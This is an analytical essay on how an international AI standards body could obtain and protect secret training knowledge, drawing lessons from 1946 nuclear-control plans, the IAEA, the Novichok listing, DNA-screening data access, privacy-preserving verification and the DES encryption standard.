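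The consultants unanimously gave up the idea they had started with, which many people at the time hoped would be adopted, that countries would renounce the bomb and let international inspectors check that they kept their word. Much of the work on atomic energy is the same for peaceful and military uses, so an inspector at a power reactor would have to judge what its owners meant to do with the plutonium.

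They also thought the inspectors' knowledge would go out of date. Inspectors can't look for a factory that uses a process they have never heard of, and a country that discovered a new process could keep it secret to get past inspection. The agency would have to be "at least as inventive and at least as well informed" as anyone trying to evade it. But good scientists wouldn't want to work there. One type of plant would need about 300 inspectors to check instruments and accounts and question staff of every rank. Barnard and colleagues called the motive for such work "pathetically inadequate".

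The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would do the dangerous work itself. It alone would mine uranium and thorium, run the plants that made material for bombs, and do research on atomic explosives. Countries and companies could do safer work under licence, such as running small research reactors, and the Authority's scientists would visit them as both advisers and inspectors. The monopoly would also make cheating easier to spot, because anybody else's uranium mine would be illegal whatever its purpose.

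Research would also keep the Authority's rules current. The Authority had to decide which activities were too dangerous to leave to individual countries, and the consultants expected new discoveries to change those decisions. They wrote that an agency unable to re-examine them would not deserve confidence. Their reasoning is similar to the first two premises of Trager and colleagues, that useful standards need frontier knowledge and that the need recurs. But the Authority needed much of its knowledge to run plants and detect cheating, which a standards body doesn't do.

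One of the consultants' own criteria soon showed why the line needed expert attention. They counted some reactors as safe partly because the fuel would be "denatured", meaning treated so that it still worked in a reactor but not readily in a bomb. They warned that later developments might change this. The government published their report on 28 March. According to a State Department press notice, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), public questions about denaturing had led to a conference of leading scientists from the wartime bomb project by 9 April. The government relied on scientists with access to the secret work to answer a question that people without access could raise.

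The consultants nevertheless rejected the view that the science was changing too fast for any system of control. They wanted arrangements to last a decade or two, and thought a few facts were firm enough to build on. The most important was that nobody could make a bomb without uranium. This held up well even after American scientists tested a hydrogen bomb six years later. The consultants had seen no prospect of sustaining on earth the fusion reactions that power the sun, and a hydrogen bomb gets much of its energy from fusion. But it needed an ordinary atomic bomb to set it off, so a country still couldn't build one without uranium or something made from it.

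### Releasing the secrets in stages

The Authority could not work without American secrets, and whatever the United States told it, the Soviet Union would sooner or later learn. In a covering letter to the report, Acheson's committee suggested that there could be at least four stages of disclosure:

| Stage | What the United States would disclose |
|---|---|
| Governments debate the plan | Enough for them to judge whether it would work |
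| The Authority comes into being | Most of the remaining science |
| The Authority prepares to run production | Industrial know-how |
| The Authority prepares to take over research on explosives | The construction of the bomb |

The committee included Leslie Groves, the general who had run the bomb project. Its members estimated that the first disclosure might save as much as a year for a country that could otherwise build a bomb in five. They seriously doubted that any country, leaving aside Britain and Canada, could manage it that fast. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, less than three and a half years after the letter. Few people were better placed than the committee's members to estimate how long the knowledge would take to spread, but they overestimated it. An AI standards body that relies on such an estimate could make the same mistake.

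The consultants were more cautious about numbers. In the report's final section, online as Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, they say that nobody could reliably estimate how much time a rival would save, because that depended on how far the rival had already got. The saving might be a year or so, or nothing significant. Soviet spies had obtained secrets from the bomb project, so the rival that mattered most would probably have learned rather little from the first disclosure. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, reports that one author cites this espionage as a reason to expect key ideas about AI to leak even under security like that at Los Alamos.

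The first disclosure was also modest by the Americans' own standards. In December 1945 seven senior scientists had sorted the project's secrets into three classes: those to publish at once, those to publish eventually, and those to keep unless effective international control existed. The consultants compared this list with what the United Nations would need to discuss their plan. Much of that information was already public, and the rest was in the first class or among about a third of the items in the second. The scientists had therefore recommended publishing the rest eventually, even without an Authority, because they thought secrecy was slowing American research.

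That comparison is a practical way to apply the fourth premise, that a leak causes harm that would not otherwise have happened. Before an AI company briefs a standards body, it could sort its methods by how soon it expects to publish them or expects rivals to discover them, then share those with the least time left as secrets first. This works best if someone outside the company checks the sorting, because a company that wants to avoid a rule can claim that all its methods belong in the third class.

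The consultants worried about disclosing too much, but they also thought the Authority might never be established if the United States released information too cautiously. Delegates needed enough general knowledge to be sure that the Americans had not left out anything relevant. A state without that knowledge would have to take the plan on trust, much as IAIO members without leading AI companies would have to take the organization's technical standards on trust.

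The United States could be fairly generous with knowledge because its lead also rested on its bombs, stockpiles and factories, which would all stay on American soil during the early stages. If the scheme collapsed, the Soviet Union would have gained some theory but no factories.

### What became of the plan

President Truman asked Bernard Baruch, an adviser to several presidents, to present an American plan to the United Nations. Baruch's speech of 14 June 1946, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), kept most of the consultants' ideas about how to handle knowledge. The Authority would lead the world in atomic research and would alone have the right to study atomic explosives. The United States would tell other governments enough to understand the proposal, and would disclose more once they had ratified a treaty.

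Baruch also pointed to a danger in the plan itself. He thought another country might need several years to build a bomb from scratch. But once the basic information was widely known and the Authority had built plants around the world, a country that seized one might have a bomb within 12 months. The Authority would have spread the technology it was meant to contain, and Baruch relied on quick punishment to deter countries from taking advantage of that.

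The consultants had deliberately left out penalties to avoid suggesting that they distrusted the Soviet Union, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. Baruch's main change was to demand certain punishment that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, with a ban on nuclear weapons first and measures to enforce it afterwards. On 30 December the UN's atomic energy commission voted ten to none to adopt a report that included Baruch's proposals, according to Kihss's report from the meeting, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* (1946). The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

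The Baruch Plan's failure is weak evidence about whether staged disclosure can work, because nobody reached the second stage. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would never have given it up, according to *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the Wilson Center's introduction to documents from Stalin's archive. A better disclosure schedule would probably not have changed Stalin's mind.

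The order of the stages may still have made the plan look worse to Moscow. The Authority's first major task was to find and control the world's uranium, so its geologists would have needed access to Soviet territory early on, while the United States still had bombs and might still be making them. Soviet foreign minister Vyacheslav Molotov condemned the plan as a way to preserve the American monopoly. Hatz reports that later researchers also blame excessive secrecy, among other causes, for the loss of support. Hatz also cites a study concluding that rivals won't see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead. A disclosure schedule for AI would face the same suspicion if the countries with the leading companies controlled the timing.

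### The International Atomic Energy Agency

The body that governments eventually created, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), resembles the one the consultants had rejected. Since 1957 the agency has promoted peaceful nuclear energy while checking that countries don't turn it to military use. Countries own their reactors, and the agency inspects them. It can report violations to the UN Security Council but can't punish anyone itself. Its technical cooperation programme also helps developing countries with nuclear projects.

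The agency's record partly supports the consultants' doubts about inspection. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how an Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear programme in 2002, after which the agency inspected and found Iran in breach of its obligations. The consultants had worried most about processes that inspectors wouldn't recognise, but in that account the inspectors' difficulty was finding hidden activity, so more research by the agency might not have helped.

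Technical cooperation is a better test of whether an international body can spread dangerous knowledge, because it transfers knowledge on purpose. In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, Brown and Kaplow (2014) collected data on the agency's projects since 1972 and examined whether countries that received aid were more likely to seek nuclear weapons. They expected some kinds of aid to make a weapons programme cheaper and therefore more tempting. They found that countries were more likely to seek weapons if they received aid related to the nuclear fuel cycle, the steps from mining uranium to dealing with used fuel. The association was large enough to matter and unlikely to be due to chance. Gartzke and Kroenig (2014), introducing the journal issue that included the study, listed this among the strongly counterintuitive findings, since the agency gives the aid as part of a bargain in which countries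 agree not to seek weapons.

Matthew Fuhrmann had already found something similar for aid between countries. His doctoral thesis, *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*, used new data on civilian nuclear cooperation and concluded that countries that receive nuclear assistance are more likely to acquire the bomb. To learn why suppliers help, Fuhrmann (2009) analysed more than 2,000 agreements that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000 in *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*. He found strong support for his view that suppliers use nuclear aid strategically, for example to strengthen allies or countries with which they share an enemy, and very little support for the idea that concern about proliferation guides them.

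The second finding complicates the first. A country with a dangerous neighbour is more likely to attract nuclear aid from the neighbour's other enemies, and it also has more reason to want a bomb. Aid and weapons programmes would then be correlated even if the aid taught the country nothing useful. The decision to build a bomb could also come first, with the government asking for civilian aid as a cover. Researchers can adjust for measurable threats, such as past wars, but a government's private intentions are much harder to measure. Few countries have started weapons programmes since 1972, so a handful of unusual cases can change the results considerably.

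Some scholars doubt that civilian nuclear aid is dangerous on the whole. Hymans (2011) argues that it may often hold back a developing country's ability to build weapons. For example, nuclear scientists with foreign contacts and interesting civilian work may find it easier to leave a weapons project, or the country. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* points to forces that work against proliferation, mostly policies that governments adopted because they had feared from the start that nuclear power would spread the bomb.

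These views are compatible with a finding that aid raises the risk. Suppose one country in a hundred would seek a bomb without aid, and two would with it. Aid would double the risk, but 98 of the hundred recipients would still never try. If the policies that followed from early warnings kept the number of countries seeking a bomb low, an AI body would need similar policies before it could expect similar results.

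Aid programmes are an imperfect parallel to standard-setting, though. The agency's projects are meant to give a country new abilities, and the experts who run them can pass on the hands-on skill that documents mostly leave out. A standards body would spread knowledge only by accident and mostly on paper, which might make it less harmful. But technical cooperation can work with technology that the leading countries have had for decades, whereas a body writing rules for frontier AI could leak something that only one company knows.

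The Frontier AI Collaborative outlined by Ho and colleagues is a much closer match, because it would share advanced AI on purpose. The IAEA also writes standards, including some for reactor safety, but neither Fuhrmann nor Brown and Kaplow studied whether those standards spread dangerous knowledge. The fuel cycle finding is probably the most useful one for an AI standards body. It suggests that the body should judge risk topic by topic, because its work on most subjects may be harmless even if some of it isn't.

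### The Novichok nerve agents

In 2019 the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) had to decide whether to publish a rule that could itself spread dangerous knowledge. The OPCW checks that its 193 members comply with the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has banned chemical weapons since 1997. An annex to the treaty lists the chemicals that need the closest control, and members must declare certain work with them and accept inspections. The ban covers any toxic chemical that someone makes or keeps for use as a weapon, even if it isn't listed.

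Novichoks are a group of nerve agents that Soviet scientists developed in secret during the later decades of the Cold War. Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had worked in the programme, revealed it in the early 1990s. Russia prosecuted him but later dropped the case. In 2008 he published a book that included what he said were the agents' structures. Even so, the control lists didn't include the agents until more than twenty years after the Convention came into force.

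Governments that knew about the agents have said little about why. The usual explanation is that they feared other states and terrorists would learn from a listing what to make. A leaked American cable from 2009 instructed diplomats not to discuss Mirzayanov's book, which fits that explanation. Politics probably mattered too, since Russia had never declared such a programme, so proposing to list the agents would have amounted to an accusation.

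Governments seem to have withheld information about the agents from the OPCW's own experts. In a 2013 report, its Scientific Advisory Board, which tells the organisation about developments in chemistry, noted a former Soviet scientist's claims about the agents but stated that it had "insufficient information to comment" on whether they existed or what their properties were. The board was supposed to warn about new dangers, but it could not do so for these agents. Governments could withhold information from an AI standards body in the same way, as Trager and colleagues expect.

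By 2013 anybody could buy Mirzayanov's book, so the organisation's silence no longer kept his claims secret, but it still avoided confirming them. A single chemist might be mistaken or lying, and a group that wanted to make the agents would have to risk time and lives to find out. If the treaty's members agreed to add the same chemicals to a control list, the group would learn that the effort would probably be worthwhile. An AI standard that restricted a rumoured training method could confirm the rumour in the same way.

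In March 2018, a Novichok nerve agent poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter in Salisbury, England. Both survived, but a woman who later came into contact with the poison died. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) confirmed Britain's identification of the substance. It left the substance's name and structure out of its public summary and gave them only to governments, in a classified report.

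That October the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of chemicals to the strictest list, and Russia made a proposal of its own. The members adopted both by consensus in November 2019, the first time they had changed the lists, and the changes took effect in June 2020. The whole procedure took about 20 months, well within the 36 months that ISO and IEC now allow a project to reach its approval stage. A quarter-century had passed since Mirzayanov's first disclosures because governments were unwilling to start the procedure, and making it faster would not have changed that.

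However, consensus lets any member block an update. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinates export controls on weapons and dual-use technology, also decides by consensus. Wasil and colleagues report that Russia has been accused of single-handedly blocking updates to the group's control lists.

The listing was probably right by 2019, because the Salisbury attack had already shown that the agents existed and worked, so a public rule confirming this could do little more harm. It is harder to say whether governments should have acted in the 1990s. Acting then might have brought declarations and inspections decades earlier and led more scientists to study how to detect the agents and treat victims, but it might also have prompted another government to begin its own programme. Secrecy didn't prevent the Salisbury attack, but that doesn't show it failed overall, because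 nobody can count the attacks it did prevent.

The drafters limited how much the new entries reveal by defining some of them as families of related chemicals. A broad entry covers the dangerous members without revealing which ones work best. An AI standards body could similarly write a rule for a wide class of training methods even if it was concerned about only one. But the rule would also burden people who use the harmless methods, and if the class has odd boundaries, a careful reader may still guess which method prompted it.

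### How AI differs

People often object to comparing AI with nuclear technology because the two differ. Critics whom Hatz reviews point out that AI has uses throughout the economy, is hard to detect, develops fast and unpredictably, and comes largely from private organisations. Hatz replies that such differences can make a comparison useful, for example by showing that a policy that worked for nuclear technology is unlikely to work for AI. Three differences matter most for a standards body.

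One difference is that training a model requires no rare material. The consultants of 1946 could build their system around uranium, and the best substitute in AI is the supply of advanced chips. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that this supply is more concentrated than that of nuclear equipment. Each of the dual-use goods that the main group of nuclear exporters controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. A government that controls chips can therefore limit what a rival does with a stolen training method, much as the American plants and stockpiles limited the damage from disclosing nuclear theory.

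But chips are a less stable basis for control than uranium, because training methods keep getting more efficient. If efficiency improves threefold a year, the lower of the estimates discussed earlier, then after ten years a developer would need only about one sixty-thousandth of the original computation for the same result. Ten years is the shorter of the periods for which the consultants hoped their system would hold. Nobody has reduced the uranium needed for a bomb by nearly that much. Belfield accepts that his proposals would be much less compelling if algorithms improved significantly, or if developers learned to train large models across many scattered sites.

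Staged disclosure would also work differently in AI because the field changes so quickly. The American plan spread its stages over years because the facts in the last stage would still be dangerous when the Authority received them. In AI, a method that a company withholds until the third or fourth stage may be common knowledge by then, so disclosing it would do little harm but also teach the standards body little. A schedule for AI would have to specify how old a method must be before the company reveals it, and the right age would differ between standards.

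Finally, private companies hold most of the knowledge. In 1946 one government controlled the secrets and could promise to release them on a timetable, even though industrial contractors had helped to produce them. Today the American government would have to obtain OpenAI's or Anthropic's training methods, by agreement or by law, before it could offer them to an IAIO. The companies would also be sharing their secrets with a body in which their competitors' governments have votes. Concern about companies' secrets has weakened one arms control treaty. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal inspections, and Wasil and colleagues report that the United States rejected a proposed method of verifying it over concerns about proprietary information.

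## Keeping secrets inside an international body

Companies and governments might share their secrets with a standards body if they trusted it to guard them. Trager and colleagues point to a model in the way the IAEA handles intelligence that governments give it about one another's nuclear programmes.

### How the nuclear agency came to use intelligence

After the 1991 Gulf War, the world learned that Iraq had hidden a massive nuclear weapons programme from the agency's inspectors. The agency then began to rely more on information from others to supplement its own inspections, according to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2012). Most of that information is public, but some is not. The agency's file on a country may contain the country's own declarations, inspection results, commercial satellite images, trade data and intelligence, according to a second Carnegie analysis (2012).

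A safeguards document from the 1960s, which the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026) reproduces, requires the agency to "take every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets". Staff may pass such secrets only to the director general and colleagues he has authorised. Intelligence needed more protection, because a photograph or transcript can reveal how a spy service got it. According to Trager and colleagues, the agency limited access to a few staff, had them sign non-disclosure agreements, punished breaches, and strengthened its physical and cyber security. Governments could also privately brief the director general and a few chosen staff.

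Powerful states use the selection process to make sure they trust the director general. Wasil and colleagues explain that a candidate needs the votes of two-thirds of the agency's 35-member board, and 13 of those seats go to countries with advanced nuclear technology. An IAIO could copy the voting rule, but it might struggle to find a candidate whom both the United States and China would trust with their companies' secrets.

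Limiting access to a few people greatly reduces the risk of a leak. Suppose, for illustration, that each person with access has a 0.5% chance of leaking something serious in any year. The chance of at least one leak in ten years is about 87% with 40 people and about 22% with five. But five people are less likely than 40 to notice a mistake in what a government tells them.

Penalties may deter leaks less than they would in a national agency. International officials generally have legal immunity for their official acts, so the organisation would have to waive that immunity before a court could try them. If an official gave a training method to their own government, that government would be unlikely to prosecute.

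The agency's standard safeguards agreement also lets a country keep its most sensitive design information at home, where agency staff can examine it without taking it away. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission decides on companies' requests to protect information, weighing their competitive position against the country's promise to cooperate with the agency. Visiting agency representatives can see relevant classified material only after the commission authorises it in writing, according to a rule reprinted by FindLaw. An IAIO could use a similar system for training methods so that it held no copies for an intruder to steal, although its staff would still remember what they had read.

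### Why protection might lead states to share more

The main evidence that such measures work comes from *The Disclosure Dilemma* (Carnegie and Carson, 2019). The paper starts with a government that knows another country is breaking the rules and wants to expose the violation, but may reveal how it found out if it does. In 1978, for example, American officials had clear signs that Pakistan had misled them about its secret nuclear weapons programme. They kept quiet, although they recognised that publicity would help other countries to act.

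Publicity can also help the violator. During the wars in Yugoslavia, Germany released drone photographs of mass graves, which let Serbian leaders go back and scatter the evidence. Carnegie and Carson describe this case in *Secrets in Global Governance* and call this kind of harm an adaptation cost. They call the political gain from exposing a violation, or from clearing one's own name, an incrimination benefit. A government faces a dilemma about disclosure only when it expects both.

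A government that makes an accusation usually can't persuade other governments by publishing its conclusion without the details, because they have nothing to check and know that the accuser has an interest in the matter. An international organisation can help if it receives the details in confidence, has its own experts check them, and publishes only its findings.

To test the theory, Carnegie and Carson collected new data on intelligence disclosures to the IAEA and analysed every known case of nuclear proliferation. They found that when the agency protected intelligence better, states shared more of it and there were fewer suspected nuclear facilities.

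The first result is easier to believe than the second. The reforms came as the Cold War ended and just after the shock of Iraq, so some countries may have given up suspect facilities for other reasons. Governments may also have become more willing to share intelligence anyway, and the agency may have improved its security because it expected to receive more. Researchers also can't count the intelligence that governments withheld. Still, governments would have had little reason to give the agency valuable intelligence if they expected it to leak.

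Like the agency, many international organisations keep secrets. Carnegie and Carson estimate that almost half have some procedure for confidential information. In a draft chapter of *Secrets in Global Governance*, they report that the organisations they studied rarely leaked sensitive information, and that small organisations with narrow tasks tended to protect it best. One official told them that members expect a few states known for cyber-espionage to get into some of his organisation's systems. The protection was still useful because it kept everybody else out.

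That is less reassuring for AI, because the states with the best spies are probably also among the few with enough chips to use a stolen training method.

### What a developer would gain by sharing

A government that gives the IAEA intelligence is usually exposing somebody else, whereas one that gives an IAIO its companies' training methods is exposing its own side. On Carnegie and Carson's theory, a state that gains nothing by incriminating others has no dilemma about disclosure for a secure organisation to solve, so it says nothing. Better security alone may therefore lead governments to share few training methods.

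Governments and companies would sometimes have reason to disclose what they usually keep secret. If American companies already used an expensive safeguard, their government might explain it to the body to get an international rule that made Chinese companies use it too. A company accused of dangerous training might open its records to clear its name. But the information the body received this way would be uneven. Carnegie and Carson warn that governments can influence whom an organisation investigates by choosing what to disclose. A government might report the dangers of a rival's AI methods but not those of its own companies' methods.

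Trade disputes may be a better guide than nuclear intelligence, because the secrets belong to companies. When the European Union complained about South Korean shipbuilding subsidies, South Korea refused to provide figures on its shipbuilders' costs, saying that they would help competitors. Outsiders could not tell whether it was protecting the companies or hiding evidence. Carnegie and Carson say in a draft that governments disclosed more commercially sensitive information after the World Trade Organization improved its confidentiality rules. However, a government can lose a trade dispute by withholding evidence, while the only consequence of withholding a training method from a standards body may be a worse standard.

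Training methods are also harder than satellite photographs to use without spreading them. The nuclear agency can treat a photograph as a tip, send inspectors to the building, and report what they find without releasing the photograph. The drafters of AI rules, however, need to understand the secret method itself.

### Checking what the body is told

Secret information can be wrong, or a government can invent it to damage a rival. Trager and colleagues stress that the IAEA kept its own ability to check what intelligence services told it, but some former insiders doubt that it checked well enough.

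The dispute was mainly about Iran. The allegations that its nuclear programme had a military side were "primarily based on intelligence information", according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. Tariq Rauf and Robert Kelley, both former IAEA staff, examined how the agency had handled the case. *Rauf and Kelley on the PMD Report and the IAEA Intel Problem* (2015), on the blog Arms Control Law, quotes their complaint that the agency has no transparent process for receiving intelligence and confirming that it is authentic.

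Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), writes in *IAEA Intelligence Acquisition Practices* that governments usually hand their intelligence to one or two senior officials or give a closed briefing at an embassy. The agency has no established way to show this material to the accused country or to its own board. In 2014 Russia's representative argued that the agency should disclose the origin of any information it used, apart from its own inspection results, and defend it in open discussion. Jenkins says there is no proof that anybody fabricated the material on Iran, but he thinks doubts about its authenticity could weaken trust in the agency.

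Russia's demand would also undo much of the protection. If the agency had to disclose where its intelligence came from, some governments would stop providing it. Rauf and Kelley suggest a system closer to the one for chemical weapons, in which the accuser presents its evidence to the organisation's executive council and the accused replies. That is fairer, but dozens of governments would see the evidence.

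In a letter on the IAEA's website, Iran complained that leaks of confidential information over two decades have been a "critical challenge" to its cooperation. Iran has an obvious interest in saying so, but a country that thinks its secrets will leak has a reason to tell inspectors less.

An IAIO would often find it harder to check claims than the nuclear agency does. Nuclear inspectors can visit a suspicious building, but an IAIO checking a claim about a training method would need to repeat expensive experiments or trust somebody who had. If it couldn't do either, a company could describe a rival's preferred method as dangerous and expect some drafters to believe it.

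### Tiered access to DNA-screening data

Biosecurity offers a second model. Companies that make synthetic DNA screen orders for dangerous sequences, and some of the data researchers use to improve the screening could also be misused. In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft scientists published a study of such screening in the journal *Science*. They left the sensitive data and software with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit in Geneva.

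According to Microsoft, the arrangement sorts the material into tiers by how much harm it could do, from summaries through detailed data to software. Researchers apply to IBBIS for access, explaining who they are and what they want to do. Biosecurity experts there review each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement with non-disclosure terms before receiving anything. The arrangement also allows material to be declassified and provides for another organisation to take over if IBBIS can't continue.

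Tiers are useful because most people need only the least sensitive material. The International Monetary Fund has a similar system, with three levels for confidential banking documents. An IAIO might sort its own material like this:

| Material | Who could see it | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|
| Test scores and training computation | All member states | The IAIO, under published rules |
| A general account of how a kind of training goes wrong | Cleared drafters of the standard concerned | An access committee of the IAIO |
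| Specific methods and settings | A few specialists, in a reading room | The developer's government |

The last column would probably cause the most argument. In the DNA arrangement, the scientists handed the decision to an outside organisation. Governments rarely do that with national secrets, and intelligence services usually share material on condition that nobody passes it on without their consent. A government with a veto over access could use it to keep out spies, but also to exclude the expert most likely to find a flaw in its argument.

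Declassification matters more in AI than in biology because many training methods soon become public, while dangerous DNA sequences stay dangerous. If every document moved down one secrecy tier after a year unless somebody gave a reason to keep it where it was, the body would have fewer secrets to guard and more experts could check its work.

### What national AI institutes have made public

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) reports that the first institutes, in Britain, the United States and Japan, had no regulatory powers. They therefore had to get access to models by agreement. In August 2024 the American institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that covered major new models before and after release, but the announcement didn't set out the confidentiality terms.

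In September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of their work with the American and British institutes, including some of what they share. They had given testers versions of models without the usual safeguards, early versions of new safeguards, and unpublished information about how the safeguards worked. This is far more than a customer sees, but it is mostly knowledge of how to attack and defend a finished model. The accounts don't suggest that the companies handed over their training methods, and they give little detail about how the institutes store the information or who inside them may see it.

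The European Union has put more of its confidentiality rules in law. The AI Act allows the Commission to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models. When evaluating a model, the Commission can also demand access to it, including its source code. Officials must protect trade secrets, ask only for data they strictly need, and delete it when they no longer need it. They may share confidential information with regulators in other countries that have agreed to protect it adequately. The clause doesn't mention international organisations, so an IAIO might need a new legal basis to receive such information from European regulators.

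### How much security training methods need

In 2024 researchers at RAND, an American research institute, described five levels of security for model weights. The third should stop criminal groups and disloyal employees, and the fifth should withstand a top-priority operation by the most capable states. The researchers thought reaching the fifth level would take years of work and help from national security agencies. A body that held the methods of several leading companies would be a target for the most capable states.

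Training methods can also be easier to smuggle out than weights. A large model's weights fill a very large file, so a company can limit how much data leaves its computers and notice a theft in progress. A description of a training method may fit on a few pages, and an expert can memorise the important parts.

The IAIO would therefore need to protect its most sensitive material somewhat as intelligence agencies do, with isolated computers, rooms without telephones and careful checks on staff. It is unclear who would do the checks. NATO relies on each member to vet its own citizens, which works reasonably well among allies. Under the same arrangement in an IAIO, the United States and China would each have to accept the other's assurance that the officials it sent were not working for its intelligence services.

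### Checking a fact without seeing the data

Some techniques would let an inspector learn one fact about a secret without learning the secret. Trager and colleagues mention them in a footnote and give differential privacy as an example. It adds random noise to a statistic so that nobody can work out an individual's data from it. This works for a census of millions but poorly for a handful of AI companies. If one of five companies raises its figure from 3 to 10, the average rises by 1.4, and noise large enough to hide that change would make the average nearly useless.

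Companies can do better by calculating together on hidden numbers. Suppose three companies each know how many times less computation their best unreleased method needs than last year's methods. The secret answers are 3, 5 and 10. Each company splits its answer into three random pieces that add up to it, keeps one, and sends one to each of the others:

| | Piece for A | Piece for B | Piece for C | Secret answer |
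|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 41 | −50 | 12 | 3 |
| Company B | −20 | 17 | 8 | 5 |
| Company C | 30 | 6 | −26 | 10 |
| Total reported | 51 | −27 | −6 | 18 |

Each company adds up the pieces it holds and reports only that total. The regulator adds the three totals, gets 18, and divides by three to get an average of 6. It never sees the individual answers. More complicated versions can find the largest answer, which a regulator would need for a compute threshold. However, A and B could work out C's answer by pooling their own answers, and any company could start with a false number.

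Secure hardware can run more complicated calculations. The inspector writes a program, and the developer reads it to check that it won't reveal too much. A protected part of a chip then loads the program and uses a key built in by the manufacturer to sign a statement confirming which program is running. The developer sends encrypted data to the chip, which outputs only the agreed answer. Both sides have to trust the manufacturer, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from such chips. Chinese and American companies might not trust chips made by each other's manufacturers.

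A developer can also prove mathematically that it followed a rule. While training a model, it publishes a hash, a short code calculated from its training records. If it later changed the records, they would no longer match the hash. It then produces a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the records satisfy the rule without revealing anything else about them. Anyone can check the proof. Producing one takes far more computation than the original calculation, so proving an entire frontier training run this way is currently impractical.

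A cheaper method is to check samples of the training run. Trager and colleagues cite a 2023 proposal by Yonadav Shavit, in which chips occasionally record a code computed from the model's weights during training. The inspector later picks a few short stretches of the run and has them repeated to see whether the developer's records lead to the same weights. If they are repeated on secure hardware, the inspector doesn't need to see the training method.

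### From checking rules to writing them

These techniques suit compliance checks, because the rule already exists and the inspector needs to know only whether a developer followed it. If OpenAI's recommendation to hide a model's reasoning from automated graders became a standard, a developer could in principle prove that its graders never received the reasoning without revealing the tasks or settings.

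The people deciding whether to adopt the standard first have to judge the risk and the cost of complying, and they can't learn from a proof which questions to ask. Somebody has to understand the method well enough to see where it might go wrong.

Secure hardware could narrow the gap. A developer might let drafters run an approved experiment on its hidden training system and see only the result, such as how often the model misbehaved with and without a safeguard. But a drafter who didn't know the method might design a poor experiment. Enough experiments would also reveal the method, since ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish between 1,024 possibilities. The developer would have to limit the number of experiments, and the drafters might reach that limit before they understood the danger.

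So some standards would still depend on people who know the secrets, and Trager and colleagues concede that the leading states will probably withhold some of those secrets. They think the problem will be worst when a standard draws attention to capabilities that also have military uses.

That reluctance could change. Wasil and colleagues expect that how much openness states accept in AI agreements will depend on how serious they think the risks are. Carnegie and Carson write in their draft that organisations tend to keep their existing confidentiality rules until an unexpected shock makes reform possible. For the nuclear agency, that shock was the discovery of Iraq's hidden programme, when the agency was more than 30 years old.

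## Standards adopted without published reasons

A state that won't reveal a secret method, even in a confidential briefing, could still tell the IAIO which rule it wants. Trager and colleagues suggest the organisation might consider such a recommendation without hearing why the rule is necessary. They compare this to a government giving the nuclear agency intelligence but not its source, and think a recommendation without reasons "may be less effective at motivating change".

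In cryptography, the design of codes that keep data private, governments have adopted standards without publishing their reasons. America's National Security Agency (NSA) protects American communications and also intercepts foreign ones, so it may know about a weakness in a code long before anyone else and have good reason to keep it secret. It has helped write public encryption standards since the 1970s, and other experts have repeatedly had to decide whether to trust it.

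### The Data Encryption Standard

In 1972 the National Bureau of Standards (NBS), now NIST, decided the United States needed a commercial encryption standard. It asked NSA for help because the agency had almost a monopoly on serious expertise, NSA official Dickie George recalls in Route Fifty's *NSA reveals its secret* (2011). IBM supplied the design, which grew out of work for a bank that wanted to protect its cash machines. The government adopted it in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard (DES).

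DES scrambles a message 64 bits at a time, in 16 rounds, using a secret 56-bit key. In every round, eight look-up tables called S-boxes each replace six bits with four. Without the S-boxes the code would be easy to break, so its security depends heavily on the numbers in them. The NBS published those numbers along with the rest of the method, but neither IBM nor the government would explain how IBM had chosen them.

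IBM had also changed the S-boxes while NSA was reviewing the design. NIST's *Data Encryption Standard*, a history of the project, reports that IBM's chief designer, Walter Tuchman, told a public workshop he made the change to meet a security requirement he hadn't known about. Some critics suspected a trapdoor, a hidden weakness that would let NSA read the messages. Mathematicians at a workshop in September 1976 discussed the "non-random structure of the S-boxes", according to NBS, but structure could indicate either a trapdoor or a careful defence.

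The same workshop concluded that DES was sound, but participants complained that they couldn't assess it fully without the design criteria. IBM replied that NSA had asked it not to discuss them. Both statements appear in the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Unclassified Summary* (1978), which cleared NSA of tampering with the design. The committee kept its full study classified, so the public couldn't check that finding either.

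Coppersmith (1994), a member of IBM's team, finally gave the explanation in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*. The designers had been defending DES against differential cryptanalysis. In this attack, the attacker gets the target machine to encrypt pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, and follows the difference from round to round. The unknown key cancels out when the attacker compares the two inputs to an S-box. If the S-box turns a particular input difference into a particular output difference much more often than expected by chance, the attacker can gradually work out the key.

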